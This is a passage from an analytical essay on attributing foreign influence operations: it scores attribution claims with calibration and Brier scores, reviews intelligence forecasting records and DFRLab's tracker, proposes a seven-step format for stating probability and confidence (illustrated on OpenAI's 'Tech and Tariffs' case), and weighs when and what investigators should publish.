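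CopyCop is the only case in the list where both claims, that AI made the content and that a state was behind it, could later be checked. The list also can't be used to estimate a success rate, because it consists of well-known cases, not a random sample.

### How to score a set of claims

With a fuller list, an analyst would group the claims by stated probability and check how often those in each group proved right. This calibration table is for an invented investigator with 40 attributions.

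| Stated probability | Claims | Proved true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 20% | 10 | 1 | 10% |

The Brier score sums up the same record in one number:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

Each claim's score is the squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. A claim made at 90% scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if true and 0.81 if false, so lower is better. The 40 claims here average 0.13, compared with 0.25 for someone who said 50% every time.

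The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error

Variance is the score the investigator would have received by giving every claim the same probability, equal to the overall share of true claims, here 25 in 40. Discrimination measures how well the stated probabilities separate true claims from false ones, and calibration error measures the gap between the first and last columns of the table. For this record the sum is 0.234 − 0.107 + 0.003, or 0.130. The improvement over 0.234 comes from discrimination, and calibration error reduces it very little.

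The row of twenty claims at 90% is weak evidence of good calibration, even though it looks perfect. The standard error of a share is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 20, which is 6.7 points, so the 95% margin is about 13 points either way. That range would extend past 100%, and a more exact calculation gives 68% to 99%. An investigator whose "90%" claims are true 75% of the time would still get 18 or more out of 20 about one time in eleven. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 140 resolved claims at the same stated probability.

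### The Canadian record

Intelligence agencies can collect that many. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts made between March 2005 and December 2011 by the Canadian unit that uses scores out of ten. A typical forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Subject experts later checked what had happened.

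The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074, which is the variance (0.240) minus discrimination (0.182) plus calibration error (0.016). Most of the calibration error came from underconfidence, as events that analysts rated as likely happened more often than they forecast. The analysts were most cautious on hard questions and those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes worked out a simple correction that, for example, treats a stated 75% as 90%. It cut the average gap between forecast and result from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6.

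The researchers had to leave out some forecasts. About 20% of those with numerical probabilities had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the analyst hadn't defined the event clearly, and roughly 16% used words like "could" that had no numerical equivalent. Adding back either group, with a middling value for each doubtful case, raised the Brier score only to between 0.09 and 0.10.

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, objected that the forecasting questions may have been easy. More than half the forecasts earned a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, where 0 is perfect, and most concerned the next six months. A weather forecaster in Phoenix, where it hardly ever rains, will get a good score too. The experts who rated each question's difficulty did so after the event, when it is hard to remember how uncertain the outcome had looked.

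That is a good reason not to compare Canadian analysts with forecasters who faced other questions, but a much weaker objection to the record itself, which showed that the unit's analysts could have been more confident in their forecasts. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, extracted 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 could be scored. It again found good calibration with some underconfidence, and it found no sign that easy topics were the main explanation. Mandel and Irwin (2021) noted in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy.

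Other groups have done far worse. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners estimated the chances that various statements were true. Statements they rated at 90% were true 57% of the time, and statements they rated at 10% were true 32% of the time. The error was larger at the high end, so they were also too inclined to believe the statements. Two minutes of training reduced the overconfidence significantly.

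Like the Canadian reports, a published attribution is written by analysts with time, colleagues and a reputation to protect, whereas the officials were answering a quick survey. But most of the survey questions concerned existing facts, as attributions do, and the officials' tendency to believe false statements is worrying for an analyst who has a single suspect in mind. The closest parallel may be Nicholas Miller's analysis, cited in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, of 199 American intelligence judgments about nuclear proliferation, another activity that governments hide. Those judgments were quite overconfident at first and improved over time.

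### Why attributions are harder to score

Unlike a forecast about the next six months, an attribution has no set date when it can be checked, and the truth may stay hidden for as long as the sponsor keeps its files secret. Loose wording makes checking even harder. For example, the description "linked, wittingly or unwittingly" to Russian influence is so broad that almost no later discovery could prove it false.

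The cases that get resolved aren't typical. A hack exposed the Social Design Agency's extensive records, but a small team that pays in cash and keeps no reports may never be exposed. It is also easier to confirm a correct attribution than to disprove a wrong one. A single contract can prove that Russia paid for an operation, but showing that it didn't usually requires finding out who did.

Suppose investigators make 100 attributions, each with a stated probability of 90%, and 80 are true. Leaks and court cases eventually confirm 30% of the true ones, or 24, and expose 5% of the false ones, or one. Of the 25 publicly resolved cases, 96% would be correct, so the investigators would look slightly underconfident when they were in fact overconfident. An organisation with determined critics could instead look less accurate than it is, because they will search much harder for its mistakes.

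### The attribution tracker

In September 2020 the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, launched the Foreign Interference Attribution Tracker, which rated attributions without waiting for the truth to emerge. DFRLab's *Making sense of foreign interference claims* (2020) explains how it worked. The database began with 65 allegations about the coming American election, involving 17 foreign countries. Each allegation earned a point for each of 18 statements that applied to it. The statements covered the source's credibility, the objectivity of the wording, the evidence and the transparency of the method. A score of 15 or more meant that the attribution was especially reliable, and 6 or fewer meant that readers should scrutinise it.

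The team also added up social media engagement with news about each allegation over the following week. Two of the allegations that drew the most engagement were among the least transparent, including a vague report that American officials had told Bernie Sanders's campaign about Russian attempts to interfere. Technology companies generally gave the best evidence for their claims, while American officials mostly offered no public evidence.

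The score rates how an attribution looks from outside. According to DFRLab's methodology for the tracker, it was not a "fact-check of the attribution itself". All 18 statements count equally, so a transparent funding stream counts as much as independent corroboration. A careful report also loses a point if it doesn't name the actors and states responsible. Nor can a score settle a conflict between good sources. DFRLab's *Evaluating contradictory foreign interference allegations in the 2020 U.S. election* (2020) described contradictory claims from normally credible organisations as the toughest to assess.

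DFRLab (2024) brought the tracker back in October 2024 with the same 18 statements and more than 40 cases, which had grown to more than 75 by January 2025. It replaced the measure of impact with daily counts of posts on X about Russian, Chinese and Iranian interference, because Meta had shut CrowdTangle, which supplied the Facebook figures, and other platforms had restricted access to their data. In July 2026 DFRLab's website still presented the tracker as a database for the 2024 election. An allegation could earn a point if a third party had corroborated it, but neither edition scored whether the allegation eventually proved true.

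## Writing an attribution that readers can use

People can check later whether an attribution was right only if the investigators wrote down exactly what they were claiming and how probable they thought it was. Leading investigators broadly accept this principle. In June 2022 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gathered about thirty of them from research groups, social media companies and governments. *Influence Operations Researchers Want Guidance on Best Practice* (Jackson, 2022) reports that they stressed that an attribution should state the investigator's confidence, use careful language and consider competing hypotheses. But they didn't always use the same terms and had no common format.

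One possible format builds on their advice, on the experiments with readers and on the American rule that separates probability from confidence:

1. Write a separate sentence for each claim: that AI made the content, that one group ran the accounts, where the operators were, who employed them and whether a government directed them.
2. Give each claim a probability word with a number beside it, such as "likely (about 75%)". The number should be the analyst's own estimate, because readers can mistake an official range for a margin of error.
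3. Put the confidence level in the next sentence, with the reason for it.
4. Name the most plausible rival explanation.
5. List what the investigators don't know.
6. Describe the new evidence that would change the judgment.
7. Write the headline last, and make it no stronger than the weakest claim in it.

The fifth step is the easiest to skip, because admitting a gap in the evidence makes an investigation look unfinished. EDMO BELUX (2026), a group that monitors disinformation in Belgium and Luxembourg, admitted one when it examined a Facebook advertisement for "Titan Gel", a dubious male enhancement product. It reported that the advertiser ran its page from Vietnam, but said this was not enough to classify the case as foreign interference.

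The workshop's ranking of evidence is a useful guide for the third step. Participants put financial documents, shared advertising accounts and private chats in which operators plan their work at the top, and posting hours and IP addresses in the middle. Language patterns and agreement with a government's views ranked lowest because other people can share or imitate them.

The ranking predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't cover prompts. A Russian phrase in a public post may have been planted to mislead investigators, but an operator has little reason to plant one in a prompt he expects nobody to read. As evidence, a prompt is therefore closer to a private chat than to a public post. That could change if operators learn from takedown reports that AI companies read the logs.

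### The "Tech and Tariffs" case, before and after

OpenAI's short summary of this case, on its web page *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026), said it had banned "likely PRC-origin accounts using AI to create comments and cartoons" about American technology policy and trade (PRC is the People's Republic of China). The full June report introduced the same case without the word "likely", as "A PRC-origin network criticizing US technological dominance and discrediting OpenAI".

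The version below follows the seven steps. OpenAI published no probabilities or confidence levels for this case, so the ones in it are illustrative.

> OpenAI has banned ChatGPT accounts, likely run from China, that attacked US tariffs. The posts drew little or no engagement. ChatGPT almost certainly (99%, illustrative) generated the comments and cartoons. Confidence is high because OpenAI matched posts on X with its own records. One group very likely (90%, illustrative) controlled the X accounts that posted them. Confidence is moderate because a user described running a "water army" of accounts, but OpenAI cannot see X's login data. The operators were likely (75%, illustrative) in China. Confidence is moderate because the users' language, VPNs and questions about Chinese policing all suggest this, but OpenAI has published no location data. The main alternative is Chinese speakers abroad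 working for clients in China. OpenAI does not know who employed the operators or whether any official ordered the posts. The users' vocabulary would fit police staff or a company that sells services to the police. A second group of X accounts, which falsely claimed that ChatGPT had exposed their data, likely (70%, illustrative) belonged to the same network. Confidence is low because this judgment relies only on the accounts' public behaviour. Both groups may have bought engagement from the same seller. X's login records could confirm or disprove the link between the two groups, and a contract or payment could identify the employer. Evidence that the users lived outside China would lower the 75% estimate.

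This is much longer than OpenAI's summary, but a reader in a hurry can stop after the headline without being misled. The 75% is based on the assumption that OpenAI used "likely" as American analysts do, but OpenAI may have meant a higher probability. Industry and government representatives at the Carnegie workshop said they typically attribute operations only when they are highly confident. If OpenAI does the same, its "likely" could mean 90%, in which case the sentence about China should read "very likely".

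The employer has no number because OpenAI's phrase "aligned with the interests of the CCP" is too vague to carry one.

### Headlines

The seventh step is a minimum requirement, because a headline that joins two claims can be less likely to be true than either one alone. The June report's introduction to the case is true only if the operators were in China and the accounts that attacked OpenAI belonged to their network. With the illustrative figures, the probability of both is 0.75 × 0.70, or about 53%, if the two claims are independent. On the American scale, that is a "roughly even chance". A headline that leaves out the second network avoids this problem.

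Journalists write their own headlines, but they base them on the wording they are given. In the data centre case, OpenAI had suspected a private company. TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026) named the country instead, as did Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, although their article began by saying that China was "likely" behind the operation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) was more careful about who was responsible but overstated the effect, since OpenAI had found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own accounts. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) was similar, but the line beneath the headline said the campaign's reach was limited.

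OpenAI wrote that the case showed "PRC-origin influence operators testing narratives against AI infrastructure". A policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, quoted the words "testing narratives" but made Beijing their subject (FDD (2026)), although it correctly described the company and its provincial clients. "PRC-origin" is easy to misread this way because it can mean either that the operators were in China or that the state sent them. "Operators in China, probably employed by a private company" would have been harder to misread.

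A reviewer from outside the investigation might have caught the phrase. Carnegie's 2022 survey of the field found that nearly three-quarters of researchers used some form of internal review and 57% used external review. The workshop suggested questions for reviewers, such as whether the report states its confidence, defines its key terms and acknowledges its assumptions. External review matters more when the investigator has a stake in the subject, as OpenAI did in both June cases.

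### Should investigators publish numbers?

Numbers make an attribution clearer, as the reader experiments showed, and let someone score it later. The arguments against publishing them are that they look more precise than they are, expose the publisher to lawsuits and give opponents something to quote.

The first objection is right that an analyst can't tell a 74% chance from a 76% chance that a government ordered a campaign. But she doesn't need to. If her true probability for a claim is p and she publishes q, her expected Brier score (where lower is better) is:

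expected score = p × (1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first part reflects how uncertain the claim is, and it stays the same whatever she publishes. The second part is the penalty for publishing a number other than her estimate. Rounding to the nearest ten moves the number by at most 5 points, which adds up to 0.0025. If she publishes only the word "likely", a reader who takes the middle of the American range, 67.5%, could be 12.5 points away from her estimate, which adds up to 0.0156, about six times as much. A round number therefore keeps nearly all the information without implying precision to a single percentage point.

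That calculation assumes she has a well-founded probability to round. For some claims about sponsors she may not, and then a range is more honest. In the earlier PRISONBREAK example, a sceptic reached 65% and a supporter over 99%, so an analyst could write "65–99%, depending mainly on how quickly an outsider could have made the video". A range that wide will look unimpressive, but readers of "probably" wouldn't see how far reasonable people could disagree.

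The legal worry is more serious. If a company names a marketing firm as the operator and gives the claim a probability of 80%, the firm's lawyers could argue that the company published a damaging accusation while believing there was a one-in-five chance it was false. One reply is that "likely" conveys the same doubt, and that a flat accusation would be harder to defend if it proved wrong. Courts in different countries may see this differently. The risk is also much greater when naming a marketing firm than when naming the Chinese government, which is less likely to sue. A company could publish its probability for the country and leave the firm unnamed until it has evidence such as a contract.

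Opponents could also misuse the numbers. A foreign ministry could respond to "75%" by announcing that OpenAI admits a 25% chance that the operators were somewhere else. But it could do much the same with "likely", and would probably deny the accusation anyway. Low probabilities are a bigger problem. If OpenAI had reported a 15% chance that Beijing ordered the tariff posts, some headlines would have read "Beijing may have ordered campaign, says OpenAI".

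The best compromise is for investigators to publish rounded probabilities for the claims they make and write "not known" for the rest. They can still privately record an estimate for every claim, published or not, and score them all against evidence that emerges later. This gives up some public accountability but is far better than keeping no record.

### Should investigators publish at all?

Some operators benefit from exposure. Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) studied more than 3,000 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency for *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*. They concluded that people had overestimated the campaign's impact and that the agency had exploited the countermeasures to strengthen its own position. According to *weapons of mass confusion*, an online essay by onepercentrule, the agency cited Western press mentions and fact-checks in its internal reports as proof of success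 when it sought more funding. Thomas Rid, who has written a history of Soviet disinformation, discussed the documents on a Lawfare podcast. The podcast described a feedback loop in which believing a threat is huge helps make it significant.

Exposing an operation may also benefit its sponsor. According to openparliament.ca, Jon Bateman told a Canadian parliamentary committee that Russia could count an exposed operation as a win if the exposure caused more fear and distrust than the operation had.

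These are good reasons to be careful about how a report describes success, but weaker reasons not to publish. A contractor that wants money will find something to boast about, with or without press coverage. Exposure also damaged the Doppelganger campaign, since reports by Meta and VIGINUM prompted sanctions. EU DisinfoLab (2024), a Brussels research group, judged that defenders had weakened the operation but not stopped it. It added that each exposure requires staff time and legal fees and can put researchers at risk, while the operators seem to have plenty of money.

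Investigators can make it harder for a contractor to use their report in a sales pitch by including figures on how the operation failed. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* gives an example from her time at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online manipulation. In October 2022, Twitter gave outside researchers data on six networks that it had traced to China and Iran and that targeted the American midterm elections. The networks had posted 705,864 tweets, and 592,333 of them (84%) had received no likes.

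Publicity can also give a small campaign an audience it never had. In *A Government Practitioner's Guide to Countering Online Foreign Covert Influence* (2021), Band, who had worked on election security at the US Defense Department, recommends matching the publicity to the threat. An operation that has affected public debate may deserve a prominent government statement. For smaller ones, he suggests exposing several at once, focusing more on the actor than on its stories, or quietly warning companies and the people the operators want to recruit. OpenAI's earlier reports, which collected many cases, fit this advice better than its June 2026 report, which was devoted to two campaigns with almost no audience. OpenAI justified that report by saying the campaigns revealed what the operators were trying to do, which is a fair reason to publish the cases but not to give them so much prominence.

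### When real people get the blame

The data centre campaign shows that people with no connection to the operators can also be harmed. In May 2026, before OpenAI published its report, the investor Kevin O'Leary claimed that two Utah organisations opposing his planned data centre were working for the Chinese government. Both denied it. He alleged that millions of dollars were involved, but WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that the nonprofit among them, Alliance for a Better Utah, had revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade.

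OpenAI tried to prevent this reading. "This was not a case of an influence operation creating a debate," Ben Nimmo told reporters. Other evidence supported his view. *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) cites a poll from May, the month before the report, in which 71% of people already opposed a data centre near them. Graphika told WIRED that Americans were leading the online opposition (*China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*).

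The accusations continued anyway. On the day OpenAI published, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate Chinese manipulation of public opinion. Nearly three months later, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which about 200, or one in a thousand, had posted about AI and energy. DiResta writes that politicians were soon treating all 200,000 accounts as a campaign against data centres.

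In September the Justice Department warned people about the penalties for acting as an unregistered foreign agent. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents*, interpreted this as a threat to opponents of AI, partly because President Trump had recently linked them to China. The notice named no particular protests, and *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, by the law firm Wiley, treats it as a reminder of existing law. Klippenstein's interpretation may therefore be too strong, but someone planning a protest could easily read the notice the same way.

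OpenAI's report didn't cause all this, since O'Leary's accusations came first, but it gave them some support. A report on a campaign that imitates a popular opinion should state near the top how many accounts it found, how few people they reached and how many others already held the view. "About 200 accounts, with almost no audience" is much harder to use to accuse a neighbour than "China-linked accounts".

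### The cost of silence

Withholding a case also has drawbacks. Band warns that a persistent operator may establish itself in a vulnerable audience and sometimes go viral. People who were recruited unwittingly, like Dark Clark's researchers in Latin America, can't quit until someone tells them. Other companies may keep hosting the accounts. DiResta reports that after X largely stopped sharing information with other platforms, the Stanford researchers found that accounts Meta had already identified were still active on X, including 81 linked to China.

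Investigators have options between silence and a public accusation. Participants at the Carnegie workshop pointed out that a platform can remove fake accounts without knowing who runs them. They also suggested that an investigator with weak evidence could share it privately with trusted partners. An emergency, such as a risk of violence, could justify sharing a less certain finding, as long as the investigator states how uncertain it is.

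A sensible default for a campaign with little reach and an unknown sponsor would be to remove the accounts, warn other companies and anyone the operators recruited, and include the case in a later collection. A named sponsor, or evidence that the story has reached mainstream media, would justify a separate report. Band argues that a company may be more credible than a government on politically charged subjects. That argument is weaker when the company has its own interest in the subject.

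### Evidence that investigators can share

Investigators often withhold evidence because operators could learn from it. They should base that decision on whether publishing it would give operators new information that they could easily act on. By this test, the usual kinds of evidence should probably go to different audiences.

| Evidence | Suitable audience | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sample posts, dates and engagement figures | The public | Repeating the propaganda |
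| All posts from the removed accounts | Vetted outside researchers | Exposing real people whose accounts the platform removed by mistake |
| IP addresses, device details and phone numbers | Investigators at other companies | Operators change them; innocent people may share them |
| Payment records and contracts | Police and sanctions authorities, then the public if the law allows | Lawsuits; revealing a source |
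| The exact rule that caught the accounts | The company's own investigators | Operators avoid it next time |

Publishing the first two rows tells operators little, because they already know what they posted. Outside analysis can also follow quickly, as in 2022, when Stanford and the Digital Forensic Research Lab published theirs six days after Twitter released its data. Such analysis can test whether the accounts worked together and whether they reached an audience, but it can't fully test the attribution to a country, because the platform keeps the login records.

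AI companies face a harder choice about whether to describe operators' internal reports publicly, because an operator can easily stop asking a chatbot to write them. OpenAI described such reports in February 2026, and Dark Clark's operators were still using ChatGPT to write theirs when OpenAI exposed them in October. Publishing these details may therefore lose investigators less evidence than they fear, though OpenAI would not see the reports of operators who had stopped using ChatGPT to write them in response.

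Investigators also need a common way to record what they share. Some workshop participants suggested DISARM, a framework adapted from cybersecurity for describing the techniques an operation uses. EU DisinfoLab (2026) has since proposed labelling each account in takedown databases with its "information manipulation set", a group of activities that appear to share operators and methods. With these labels, researchers could follow one operation across platforms. EU DisinfoLab also wants a reliable process for basing EU sanctions on such evidence.

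Shared labels could spread mistakes, because copies of one platform's wrong label would look like separate attributions. Each label should therefore record who first assigned it, the evidence they saw and the probability they gave it at the time.
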